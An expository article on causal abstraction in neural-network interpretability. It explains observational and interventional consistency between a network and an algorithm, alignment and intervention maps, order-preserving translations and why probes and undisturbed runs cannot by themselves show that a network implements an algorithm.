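# Observational and interventional consistency in causal abstraction: when a neural network implements an algorithm

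## What is claimed when a network is said to implement an algorithm?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description of a system is faithful to a more detailed one. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and, most actively, artificial neural networks. For a neural network, the detailed description is the network itself, with its thousands or billions of numerical parts, and the simple one is an algorithm that a person can read. In the usual informal reading, given in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a network "implements" an algorithm if the two behave similarly under interventions, that is, when someone changes parts of them from outside.

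Someone who has a trained network's files can look up every weight and replay every multiplication, and still not know how the network solves its task. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this situation to that of the cognitive scientist, who may describe a mind by its biochemistry or its outward behaviour but usually wants a description between the two, in terms of steps and intermediate results. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is a description at this middle level. One can tell a plausible story about the inner steps of almost any well-behaved network, and the theory exists to separate such "just-so" stories from descriptions that the network's workings support.

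### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables or from the inputs, together with rules for what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. To run the model, one fills in the inputs and computes each variable after the ones it depends on. If no variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly, each input gives exactly one result.

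Suppose an algorithm A adds three numbers in two steps, first computing S = x1 + x2 and then Y = S + x3. On the input (1, 3, 5) it gets S = 4 and Y = 9, and on (4, 5, 6) it gets S = 9 and Y = 15. The example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), and the numbers come from an explanatory post by the Stanford AI Lab.

An intervention replaces the function that computes a variable, in the simplest case by fixing the variable at a chosen value. Suppose A is running on (1, 3, 5) and someone fixes S at 9, the value it takes when A runs on (4, 5, 6). The inputs x1 and x2 are still 1 and 3, but S no longer depends on them, and the last step gives Y = 9 + 5 = 14. An interchange intervention like this one runs a model on a *base* input, here (1, 3, 5), but takes one internal value from a run on a *source* input, here (4, 5, 6). The result, 14, is not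 the correct sum for either input. The intervention can yield information that ordinary runs cannot because it combines x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and S = 9, a state that A never reaches on its own.

An intervention can change how a variable is computed instead of fixing its value. For example, replacing the addition in S with subtraction gives S = –2 and Y = 3 in the base run. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define intervention generally as the replacement of one function by another. Most experiments on networks, however, fix values.

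A neural network is literally a causal model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the neurons as the variables and the multiplications by weight matrices between layers as the functions. A variable's value is the neuron's activation, the number it holds on a given input. To intervene, one stops the calculation at some layer, overwrites an activation and runs the later layers from there. This takes a few lines of code and the result is exact, whereas a neuroscientist can intervene on a brain only crudely.

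What counts as a variable is partly a choice. Sun and Toneva point out that one can treat each neuron as a variable or, at the other extreme, treat the whole network as a single variable that turns inputs into outputs. The single-variable model is perfectly accurate but doesn't explain how the network works.

### Why equal outputs do not settle the matter

A network that always adds three numbers correctly does not necessarily implement algorithm A, which adds x1 and x2 first and then adds x3. It may instead implement algorithm B, which computes T = x2 + x3 first and then Y = x1 + T. The two algorithms produce the same output for every input because (x1 + x2) + x3 = x1 + (x2 + x3).

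| Run | A: intermediate S | A: output | B: intermediate T | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 3, 5) | 4 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Source input (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Base input, intermediate value from the source run | 9 | 14 | 11 | 12 |

The outputs differ only in the last row. A larger test set would not help distinguish the algorithms, because even a complete list of inputs and outputs fits both. Such a list also fits a network that adds the three numbers in one step and has no intermediate sum.

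The same thing happens outside arithmetic. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for duplicates. For each procedure, they trained 100 networks of varying size to preserve its causal structure. All 600 networks scored above 96%. A score in that range therefore doesn't show which of the six procedures a network uses, though here the researchers built in the differences deliberately.

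Networks that behave the same can also differ internally without anyone planning it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained thirty recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence is odd or even. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of hidden units whose activations, when copied in from another run, would make the output follow that run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is limited evidence that the networks use different *algorithms*, since two units and four units could encode the same odd-or-even variable, but it does show that networks with perfect accuracy can differ in their internal arrangement.

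He and colleagues also prove a sharper result for two small noisy systems, a network with feedback and a simple chain. At a fixed delay between input and output, the two have identical input-output statistics, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

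A network can be highly accurate even when the intended description of its algorithm is wrong. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), every network in the class studied scored at least 97.6% on fresh images of the kind already observed. The networks with the best scores, 100%, relied on the colour of the ink, which always indicated the correct answer in those images. Yet the intended description gave the wrong prediction for 52% of the tested interventions on these networks.

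### Translating between network and algorithm

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires a way to translate between them, because the network contains activations, while the algorithm contains variables that stand for things such as sums or grammatical subjects. The detailed model, here the network N, is called the low-level model, and the simpler algorithm A is called the high-level model. An *alignment map* τ translates states of N into states of A. An *intervention map* ω translates an intervention, meaning a change that someone makes to N, into the corresponding change to A.

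Let N be a tiny network with one hidden unit, h = x1 + x2, and an output y = h + x3. The obvious τ leaves the inputs unchanged and maps h to S and y to Y. The obvious ω maps "fix h at 9" to "fix S at 9". On the base input, N computes h = 4 and y = 9, which τ maps to S = 4 and Y = 9, the values A computes. Fixing h at 9 changes the network's output to 14, and fixing S at 9 changes A's output to 14 too. More generally, fixing h at any value v gives y = v + x3, and fixing S at v gives Y = v + x3. Interventions on the inputs or the output match as well, so N implements A.

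A network that runs B fails under the same reading of its hidden unit, because that unit has the value 8 on the base input, where S should be 4.

Usually τ is more complicated. Suppose the hidden unit stores twice the sum, h = 2(x1 + x2), and the output unit computes y = h/2 + x3. The network still implements A, but τ must now halve h to obtain S, and ω must translate "fix h at 18" into "fix S at 9". If τ, which translates states, changes, then ω, which translates interventions, must change to match.

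The maps may also discard information, and in interesting cases they must. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network for a comparison task. The input is two pairs of bits, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The algorithm has one intermediate variable per pair, equal to 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and then checks whether those two variables agree. The network has two hidden layers of four units each. Two units in the first layer handle the first pair. One computes the first bit minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. Their values are therefore (0, 0) for a matching pair and (1, 0) or (0, 1) for a mismatch. The map τ sends (0, 0) to 1 and the other two patterns to 0, and it ignores the second hidden layer.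 Fixing the two units at (1, 0) and fixing them at (0, 1) are therefore different interventions on the network that correspond to the same intervention on the algorithm.

For a network that nobody designed, τ is a hypothesis about where the algorithm's variables are, and researchers have to search for them. The variables may not correspond to neat groups of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that earlier researchers found no satisfactory grouping in a network trained on a comparison task of this kind, but that the algorithm's variables appeared after the hidden layer's coordinates were rotated.

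### What the claim is good for

People attribute an algorithm to a network to predict what it will do after further training or on inputs outside the small sample they have observed, which a table of past inputs and outputs cannot tell them. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child has the general algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Failure would count against the attribution. The prediction depends on the new items being represented by the same variables as the old ones, and a mapping that holds on familiar inputs does not by itself guarantee this.

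Huang and colleagues tested the connection between mechanism and prediction in language models. In one of their five tasks, the model must determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and they make the inputs unfamiliar by replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign. Their most successful method starts from internal variables identified in earlier work. It copies a variable's value from the run on a new input into runs on inputs the model is known to get right, and checks whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, the method predicts a correct answer on the new input. Averaged over tasks, it improved on earlier methods by 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. This is decent evidence that causal variables carry over to new conditions. However, the method predicts only whether the model will be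 right, and a full account of the algorithm should also predict which wrong answer to expect.

If a network implements an algorithm, the algorithm should also predict the effects of editing the network's internal states. For example, if a network adds by carrying digits, changing a carry from 0 to 1 should raise the next digit of the answer and leave alone whatever does not depend on that carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Simple classifiers could recover the carries from the model's activations, which is consistent with column addition. But exchanging the supposed carry information between 64 matched pairs of problems produced the complete answer that the algorithm predicted in only 1.6% of cases at an early stage of post-training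 and 12.5% at the final stage. Overwriting whole activations, a cruder method, never produced it.

Dalton does not rule out a carry variable, which may be spread over many places or stored in a form that these methods miss. But a network may not use a value that classifiers can read from it. Anyone who had relied on the classifiers alone to edit the model would nearly always have got a different answer from the one they expected.

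One could therefore require *observational consistency*, which means that τ translates every undisturbed run of the network into the algorithm's undisturbed run on the same input. One could also require *interventional consistency*, which means that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

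## What exactly does each condition require?

Most definitions of causal abstraction contain a single consistency condition, which concerns interventions. Zennaro (2022) found this in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, which reviewed the definitions then available. Sun and Toneva write one equation for runs without interventions and another for runs with them, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

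### The two equations

Let the low-level model have an input U and variables v1, v2 and so on. A function f_k computes each variable v_k from the input and from its parents, written Pa(v_k), which are the variables it depends on directly. The high-level model has variables and functions of its own. The alignment map τ, for which Sun and Toneva write π, assigns a group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and turns the values in the group into a value of that variable. For a high-level variable ṽ, the observational equation is

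ṽ = τ( ⋃ f_k(Pa(v_k), U) ).

To get the right-hand side, one runs the low-level model without intervening on it, collects the values that the functions f_k compute for all the variables in ṽ's group (the union ⋃), and translates them into a value for ṽ. The left-hand side must be the value that the high-level model computes for ṽ with its own functions on the same input. If the equation were instead used to define ṽ, every network would satisfy it for every algorithm.

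The interventional equation is

τ(do(v_k ← f)) = do(τ(v_k) ← ω(f)).

do(v_k ← f) is the usual notation for the intervention that replaces f_k with f, and ω maps f to the function that replaces the high-level variable's own function. The equation requires that intervening and then translating (the left side) give the same result as translating first and then intervening (the right side), which means that the two operations must commute.

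The notation is a little loose, since τ applies to groups of variables in one place, to their values in another and to whole models in a third. Sun and Toneva also require τ and ω to be surjective, so every high-level variable and every high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart. They put no limit on how complicated τ may be, although they prove that without any restrictions, comparing algorithms amounts to comparing outputs.

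### Two routes to the same place

Each equation can be drawn as a square in which both routes from one corner to the opposite corner must give the same result.

The starting corner is an input for observational consistency, and an input together with an intervention on the network N for interventional consistency. One route runs N and then maps the result up with τ. The other maps the starting corner up first, using ω to translate any intervention, and then runs the algorithm A.

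One network in the running example stores twice the sum in its hidden unit, with h = 2(x1 + x2) and y = h/2 + x3. It is a good test because its τ has to halve h to get S. The routes for the input (1, 3, 5) are as follows.

| Change to N | Through N, then τ | Through ω, then A |
|---|---|---|
| None | h = 8, y = 9, so S = 4, Y = 9 | No change: S = 4, Y = 9 |
| Fix h at 18 | h = 18, y = 14, so S = 9, Y = 14 | Fix S at 9: S = 9, Y = 14 |
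| Fix y at 20 | h = 8, y = 20, so S = 4, Y = 20 | Fix Y at 20: S = 4, Y = 20 |
| Compute h as 2(x1 – x2) | h = –4, y = 3, so S = –2, Y = 3 | Compute S as x1 – x2: S = –2, Y = 3 |

The top row is the observational square, and the other rows are interventional squares. In every row the whole state has to match, including the intermediate value. When an intervention fixes h, the choice of ω guarantees the match at S, so the test is whether Y also matches. When an intervention fixes y, the match at Y is guaranteed, and the test is whether S is unchanged.

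Algebra extends the check to all inputs and all values. Without interventions, N computes h = 2(x1 + x2) and y = x1 + x2 + x3. These translate to S = x1 + x2 and Y = x1 + x2 + x3, which are the values A computes, so N and A are observationally consistent. Fixing h at any value v gives y = v/2 + x3, which translates to S = v/2 and Y = v/2 + x3. Fixing S at v/2 in A gives the same pair. Fixing y at w in N and Y at w in A leaves h and S unchanged, and fixing both variables in each model leaves nothing to compute.

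When an intervention replaces a function, ω has to translate the new function's inputs as well as its output. Suppose someone makes the output unit multiply instead of add, so that y = h × x3. The corresponding change to A is Y = 2S × x3, because S is half as large as h. On (1, 3, 5), both routes give S = 4 and Y = 40. With this rule for ω, N and A are interventionally consistent too.

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equations exactly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, and then tested algorithm A on it. In the middle layers, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sum of either other pair, but it predicted the effects of only some of the interventions. A fails at those layers because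 the equations must hold for every intervention.

### Adding the input

The equations above leave the input in the background. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, write it out. Let M_L(u, i) be the complete state of the low-level model when it runs on input u under intervention i, and let M_H do the same job for the high-level model. Their condition is

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

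for every low-level input u and every intervention i on an agreed list. The new symbol τ_U is a map that translates inputs. In the running example it does nothing, because N and A receive the same three numbers. If N received photographs of handwritten digits, τ_U would have to turn each photograph into the number it shows. Pîslar and colleagues use the same equation for neural networks and call the input map δ.

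With i as the empty intervention, and with ω leaving it empty, the equation becomes τ(M_L(u)) = M_H(τ_U(u)), which is observational consistency.

### The version with probabilities

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) first stated the condition in terms of probabilities. It addresses systems such as a litre of gas, which contains around 10^22 molecules. Nobody can track each one, but a model with only temperature and pressure may still predict correctly what happens when someone heats the gas. The paper uses structural equation models, which are causal models where each variable depends on other variables and on a random noise term. Under a given intervention, such a model therefore yields a probability distribution over states instead of a single state.

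Call the low-level model's variables X and the high-level model's variables Y. For each intervention i on the list, one takes the distribution of X under i and applies τ to every state in it, which gives a distribution over high-level states. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level one if

P^i_τ(X) = P_Y^do(ω(i))

for every i on the list. The left side is the translated low-level distribution under i, and the right side is the distribution that the high-level model gives under ω(i). The map ω must also be surjective and must preserve a certain order among interventions, a requirement that the examples below explain.

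In a neural network, the randomness can come from the choice of inputs. In the running example, suppose x1, x2 and x3 are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and we fix h at 18. After translation, S is always 9 and Y is equally likely to be any whole number from 10 to 19. Fixing S at 9 in A gives the same distribution.

The equation is hard to satisfy when τ discards information. Suppose two low-level variables w1 and w2 both affect z, with z = 3w1 + 3w2 plus noise, and the high-level model keeps only their average W. Fixing (w1, w2) at (1, 5) and fixing them at (5, 1) are then the same high-level intervention, "fix W at 3". Both give z = 18 plus noise, so a high-level model with z = 6W plus noise matches both. If instead z = 3w1 + w2 plus noise, the two interventions give 8 and 16 plus noise. Since ω translates both into "fix W at 3", no high-level model can match them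 both. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of causes and effects, averaging works if every cause has the same total effect and the interventions on the list set all the causes at once.

The probabilistic equation is weaker than the deterministic one in one respect. Suppose N outputs the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and A outputs the opposite of the same toss. Both output 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so their distributions match even though their outputs differ on every toss. An equation that must hold for each input separately fails here, provided both models get the same input. If we could choose τ_U freely, we could have it swap 0 and 1 when mapping the network's input to the algorithm's, and the outputs would then match. Sun and Toneva rule this out by giving the network and its interpretation the same input variable.

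Beckers and Halpern prove that some τ_U satisfies the deterministic equation exactly when, for every probability distribution over the low-level inputs, some distribution over the high-level inputs satisfies the probabilistic equation. The deterministic form is the natural one for a network that always gives the same result on the same input.

### Is doing nothing just another intervention?

Observational consistency is the simplest case of interventional consistency, with no intervention, provided that the tested interventions include the empty intervention and ω translates it into the empty intervention, neither of which is guaranteed.

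Beckers and Halpern give a small example in which two models agree under every listed intervention but can disagree when nobody intervenes, because the empty intervention is not on the list. The low-level model has three independent variables, X1, X2 and X3, each 0 or 1, and the high-level model has two, Y1 and Y2. The map τ sets Y1 to 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and sets Y2 to 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. If every intervention on the list fixes X3 at 0, τ copies X1 to Y1 and X2 to Y2, so a high-level model with two independent variables matches the low-level model in every listed case. But when nobody intervenes and X3 happens to be 1, τ gives Y1 = Y2 = 1 whatever X1 and X2 are, while the high-level model gives Y1 = Y2 = 0 if X1 and X2 are both 0.

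The other possible error is in ω. In Sun and Toneva's notation, replacing the function f_k with itself changes nothing and is therefore the empty intervention. For this intervention, the interventional equation requires the undisturbed low-level model to translate into the high-level model under ω(f_k), but it doesn't require ω(f_k) to be the high-level variable's original function. If their separate observational equation also holds, then ω(f_k) cannot change any undisturbed high-level run.

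Rubenstein and colleagues constructed a case in which ω does go wrong. Let a and b be random numbers, where a is not always 0. The low-level model is

X1 = a, X2 = –a, X3 = X1 + X2 + b.

The two appearances of a cancel, so undisturbed X1 + X2 is always 0. The high-level model is

Y1 = c, Y2 = Y1 + d,

where c has the same distribution as a, and d the same distribution as b. The map τ adds X1 and X2 to get Y1 and copies X3 to get Y2. The list has three low-level interventions, and ω matches them as follows.

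| Low-level intervention | Result after τ | Matched with | High-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y1 = 0, Y2 = b | Fix Y1 at 0 | Y1 = 0, Y2 = d |
| Fix X2 at 0 | Y1 = a, Y2 = a + b | None | Y1 = c, Y2 = c + d |
| Fix X1 and X2 at 0 | Y1 = 0, Y2 = b | Fix Y1 at 0 | Y1 = 0, Y2 = d |

The distributions agree in every row, ω is surjective because each high-level intervention appears at least once, and the list includes the empty intervention. Yet the high-level model is wrong about how the system behaves without intervention. If a is equally likely to be 1 or –1, the low-level system with no intervention always gives Y1 = 0, while the high-level model with no intervention never does. The equation holds only because ω maps the empty low-level intervention to a high-level intervention that fixes Y1, and maps a nonempty low-level intervention to the empty high-level one.

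### Why order matters

To exclude such cases, Rubenstein and colleagues rank interventions. They write i ≤ j if j fixes everything that i fixes, at the same values, and possibly more. For example, "fix X2 at 0" ≤ "fix X1 and X2 at 0". Many pairs, such as "fix X1 at 0" and "fix X1 at 1", can't be ranked against each other. A map ω preserves order if ω(i) ≤ ω(j) whenever i ≤ j.

The matching in the table breaks this rule. Doing nothing ranks below fixing X2, so the translation of doing nothing should rank below the translation of fixing X2. But doing nothing translates to "fix Y1 at 0", which does not rank below doing nothing, the translation of fixing X2.

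An exact transformation requires ω to be surjective and to preserve order, which forces it to translate the empty intervention ∅ into the empty intervention whenever both models list it. The low-level ∅ ranks below every other low-level intervention, so ω(∅) ranks at or below the translation of every low-level intervention. Because ω is surjective, those translations include every listed high-level intervention, among them the high-level ∅. Only ∅ ranks at or below ∅, so ω(∅) = ∅. An exact transformation between models that both list the empty intervention therefore always includes observational consistency in its probabilistic form.

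Rubenstein and colleagues give a further example to show why they require ω to preserve order instead of just requiring ω(∅) = ∅. The example uses the same τ as before, but the low-level model is now X1 = 1, X2 = a and X3 = X1 + X2 + b, and the high-level model is Y1 = 1 + c and Y2 = Y1 + d.

| Low-level intervention | Result after τ | Matched with | High-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y1 = 1 + a, Y2 = 1 + a + b | None | Y1 = 1 + c, Y2 = 1 + c + d |
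| Fix X2 at 0 | Y1 = 1, Y2 = 1 + b | Fix Y1 at 1 | Y1 = 1, Y2 = 1 + d |
| Fix X1 and X2 at 0 | Y1 = 0, Y2 = b | Fix Y1 at 0 | Y1 = 0, Y2 = d |

Every row now agrees, and the two systems match without interventions. A problem arises when interventions are added one at a time. In the low-level system, one can fix X2 at 0 and then also fix X1 at 0 without undoing the first intervention. The corresponding steps in the high-level model are to fix Y1 at 1 and then at 0, and the second step contradicts the first.

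Each row of the last table is correct, so the table gives the right result for each intervention separately, but it doesn't support reasoning about how interventions combine, which is a large part of what a causal model is for. The running example does support such reasoning. One can fix h at 18 and then also fix y at 20, and the corresponding steps in A, fixing S at 9 and then Y at 20, do not conflict. The last table satisfies observational and interventional consistency but not order preservation, which exact transformation also requires.

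### Deriving ω from τ

In both examples, someone chose ω by hand to make the rows agree. Beckers and Halpern object that a freely chosen ω can mask real differences between the models, so they derive ω from τ. To translate a low-level intervention i, one takes all the low-level states compatible with it, including states the model would never reach on its own, and applies τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, then ω(i) is the intervention that fixes those variables at those values. Otherwise, i has no translation.

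In the running example, the states compatible with "fix h at 18" are those with h = 18 and any y. They translate to the states with S = 9 and any Y, so "fix h at 18" translates to "fix S at 9", as it should.

The empty intervention is compatible with every low-level state. If τ is surjective on states, translating all the low-level states gives all the high-level ones. This leaves no high-level variable restricted to a particular value, so ω(∅) = ∅.

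This argument depends on τ being surjective. Suppose someone adds a variable "mode" to A and defines τ so that it maps every network state to a high-level state with mode = 1. High-level states with any other value of mode then have no counterpart in the network. The derived translation of doing nothing is "fix mode at 1", so the undisturbed network corresponds to the algorithm under an intervention.

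The derived ω also preserves order. Fixing more low-level variables leaves fewer compatible states, so the translation cannot allow more high-level states and must fix at least as much. With the derived ω, both examples by Rubenstein and colleagues show a mismatch. When X1 and X2 always cancel, the empty low-level intervention must now translate to the empty high-level one, which gives the wrong distribution for Y1. When X1 is always 1, the states compatible with fixing X2 at 0 still allow any value of X1 + X2, so this intervention also translates to the empty one. The low-level system then gives Y1 = 1, while the high-level model without intervention gives Y1 = 1 + c, and these agree only if c is always 0.

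Deriving ω does not help if the empty intervention is missing from the list. In the example where every intervention fixes X3 at 0, τ is surjective and ω would translate the empty intervention correctly, but it is not required to because that intervention is not on the list. Beckers and Halpern go on to define stricter notions of abstraction that put more interventions on the list.

Papers also differ in how they represent running a model on an input. Geiger and colleagues treat inputs as ordinary variables and run a model on an input by intervening on them. Under this convention, every run on a chosen input counts as an intervention, even if nobody intervenes on the model's internal variables. Observational consistency is then the part of interventional consistency that concerns interventions on the inputs alone, and it requires ω to translate these into interventions on the high-level inputs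 alone.

### The same squares in category theory

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how maps combine. It routinely uses square diagrams that commute, meaning that both routes through the square give the same result. Several authors have restated causal abstraction in this language, usually as a *natural transformation*, a family of translation maps for which all the squares of a certain kind commute.

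Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, draw one square for each high-level variable. The top edge is the low-level computation that leads from the variable's parents to the variable, the bottom edge is the high-level function, and both sides are τ. They prove that, for probabilistic causal models, all these squares commute exactly when the two models agree on every interventional distribution. The running example has two such squares. For S, halving 2(x1 + x2) must give x1 + x2. For Y, h/2 + x3 must equal x3 plus the translation of h, for every value of h and x3. Checking these two functions replaces checking infinitely many interventions. It also covers the run without interventions, since one can follow the squares from the inputs to the output without fixing any variable.

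D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, arrange things differently. They draw an observational square, which leads from the noise to the undisturbed states at each level, and next to it an interventional square, which leads from the undisturbed states to the states after an intervention. The equation for the interventional square is

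α ∘ M_ι = M_κ ∘ α.

Here α translates low-level states into high-level ones, as τ does, and the circle means "after". The intervention ι is a change to the low-level model, and κ is its translation. M_ι and M_κ map undisturbed states to the states after each intervention. If ι and κ are both empty, these maps can leave every state unchanged. Both sides of the equation then reduce to α, and the square commutes whatever the two models compute. In this formulation, adding the empty intervention to the list doesn't test anything, so one has to check the observational square separately.

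## How can a description fit every undisturbed run and fail under intervention?

A network can compute a value that an algorithm specifies without using it. For example, a network can add three numbers with two hidden units, a = x1 + x2 and c = x1 + x2 + x3, and an output unit y = c. Unit a has no outgoing weight, so nothing later depends on it. Suppose we describe this network with algorithm A (S = x1 + x2, then Y = S + x3) and an alignment map τ that takes S from a and Y from y.

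The description makes no errors when nobody intervenes. On the base input (1, 3, 5), the network computes a = 4 and y = 9, which translate to S = 4 and Y = 9, the same values A computes. The same holds on every other input, so the network and A are observationally consistent. But if we fix a at 9, its value on the source input (4, 5, 6), and run the network on the base input, the unit c still adds 1, 3 and 5, so y stays at 9. A with S fixed at 9 gives Y = 14.

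If we fix a at any value v, the network still outputs x1 + x2 + x3, while A predicts v + x3. The two agree only if v = x1 + x2, in which case the intervention changes nothing. The output stays the same because τ takes S from a alone. If an alignment combines an inert direction with an active one, an intervention can change the output. A correctly predicts the effects of interventions on c and y, so its only error is making Y depend on S. If we keep τ and replace A with the description S = x1 + x2, Y = x1 + x2 + x3, every intervention matches, because S no longer affects Y, just as a doesn't affect the network's output.

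### When τ merges states with different effects

In other cases the problem is τ itself. Rubenstein and colleagues recount how researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total. In some experiments a higher total led to more heart disease, and in others to less. The total is the sum of two forms of cholesterol, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease.

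A model based on the total could look right before an intervention. As an invented example, let the risk score be LDL minus HDL, and suppose that LDL is always twice HDL in people whose diet nobody has changed. Their total is then three times their HDL and their score equals their HDL, so "score = total / 3" fits all of them.

| Case | LDL | HDL | Total | True score | Total / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
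| First person, undisturbed | 120 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Second person, undisturbed | 140 | 70 | 210 | 70 | 70 |
| First person, LDL raised by 30 | 150 | 60 | 210 | 90 | 70 |
| First person, HDL raised by 30 | 120 | 90 | 210 | 30 | 70 |

The model predicts that raising the first person's total by 30 will raise the score by 10, but the score actually rises or falls by 30, depending on the diet. No formula that uses only the total can fix this, because the last two rows have the same total and different scores. The same problem arises with the average of two causes that have unequal effects.

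Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state the general requirement, which they call the *abstract invariance condition*. Let v and v′ be two low-level states that τ merges, so τ(v) = τ(v′). Let C be any group of low-level variables that together make up one high-level variable, and let τ_C be the part of τ that translates this group. For every setting u of the noise, the condition requires

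τ_C( f_k(pa_k, u) for all k in C ) = τ_C( f_k(pa′_k, u) for all k in C ),

where pa_k and pa′_k are the values that the parents of variable k have in v and in v′. In other words, if τ treats two states as the same, whatever the model computes from them must also come out the same after translation. Xia and Bareinboim prove that some high-level model agrees with the low-level one on all observations, interventions and counterfactuals exactly when the low-level model, or another with the same distributions, meets this condition.

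Their version of the cholesterol case uses variables that are either 0 (low) or 1 (high). A person gets heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, except that noise reverses the outcome 10% of the time. Forcing LDL high and HDL low gives a 0.9 probability of disease, and forcing the reverse gives 0.1. Total cholesterol is 1 in both cases, so it fails under intervention here too. Using the difference between LDL and HDL instead solves the problem, because it merges only "both low" with "both high", and the probability of disease is 0.1 in each.

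Whether states can be safely merged depends on what happens downstream. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, give the example of two pictures of the same animal, one of them rotated. Merging them is harmless if the outcome is a label of "cat" or "dog", but an error if the outcome is whether the animal is lying on its side. Without knowing the downstream functions, one can be sure of meeting the condition only by choosing a τ that merges no states and therefore doesn't simplify the model. This is less of an obstacle with a neural network, because one can put the network into each of the merged states and compare the results.

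The inert neuron does not violate the abstract invariance condition. Because c only passes its value on, we can write the output directly as y = x1 + x2 + x3, and τ then merges no states that lead to different results. A faithful high-level model with this τ exists, in which S is a by-product. The condition can therefore establish whether a correct description is possible with τ, but not whether A is that description.

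### What undisturbed runs leave open

In every undisturbed run of the network above, a equals x1 + x2. The output could therefore depend on a, on the inputs directly, or on any mixture of the two, and nobody could tell from watching. Suppose the output is

y = k·a + (1 – k)(x1 + x2) + x3

for some fixed number k. Without interventions the terms in k cancel and y is always the correct sum. Fixing a at 9 on the input (1, 3, 5) gives y = 9 + 5k, which is 14 if k = 1, 9 if k = 0 (the inert neuron), and 11.5 if k is one half. Infinitely many networks fit all the undisturbed runs, and A describes only one of them correctly. An intervention can find k because it breaks the equality between a and x1 + x2.

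Xia and Bareinboim give a general result of this kind. They adapt an earlier theorem to abstraction. The theorem concerns a hierarchy of three kinds of causal fact: what one observes, what happens under interventions, and what would have happened had things been different. Informally, a high-level model that matches a low-level one on observations will almost never match it on either of the other two. "Almost never" has the same sense as for k, where only one of infinitely many values is right. The result applies to models constrained only by the observations. Further assumptions, for example about which variables can affect which, may settle some interventional questions.

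A medical example in the same paper shows how large the error can be. A cancer drug comes in two doses. Half the population is wealthy, wealthy people are much more likely to take both doses, and the drug works only in wealthy people, who have better nutrition and care. The high-level model drops wealth and replaces the two doses with a single treatment variable that equals 1 if the patient took both. Among patients who took both doses, 85.3% recover, because 94% of them are wealthy. The high-level model reproduces this figure and every other observational probability. But it also predicts that 85.3% would recover if everyone had to take both doses, when the true figure is 50%.

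Xia and Bareinboim keep the same τ and build a second high-level model in which a hidden factor, representing wealth, affects both treatment and recovery. That model gives 50%, so the failure here, as with the inert neuron, does not come from τ.

An example by Beckers and Halpern shows most clearly how little the observational condition can require. They take two models with nothing in common, allow only the empty intervention on each, and give each a single input that occurs with probability 1. For instance, one model could be algorithm A on the input (1, 3, 5), which ends in the state S = 4, Y = 9, and the other could be a model of a traffic light that ends in the state "red". One map sends every state of A to "red", and another sends every state of the traffic light to S = 4, Y = 9. Each map turns one model's distribution under the empty intervention into the other's, so each model counts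 as an exact transformation of the other.

Beckers and Halpern explain that a high-level model can be arbitrary in situations that no permitted intervention and no input of positive probability produces. Their first remedy, requiring the match for *every* probability distribution over the low-level inputs, does not exclude the example, although they say it does. If the traffic light keeps its single input, a map that sends everything to "red" still matches under any distribution over A's inputs. Their later requirement that τ be surjective does exclude the example, because a constant map reaches only one high-level state.

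A surjective τ is not enough if the only intervention on the list is the empty one. The τ for the inert neuron reaches every pair of values for S and Y, and the network matches A under every distribution of inputs, so A would count as an abstraction of a network that never uses S.

### Probes

Researchers can intervene on a neural network directly, but much research has relied on *probes*, which use only undisturbed runs. A probe is a small model, often just a linear formula, that researchers train to predict some variable from a network's activations, like the classifiers that recovered carries in Dalton's study. It serves as a candidate for the part of τ that yields that variable. If the network always gets the right answer and a probe always recovers S, then the network is observationally consistent with A. The network with the inert neuron would meet both conditions.

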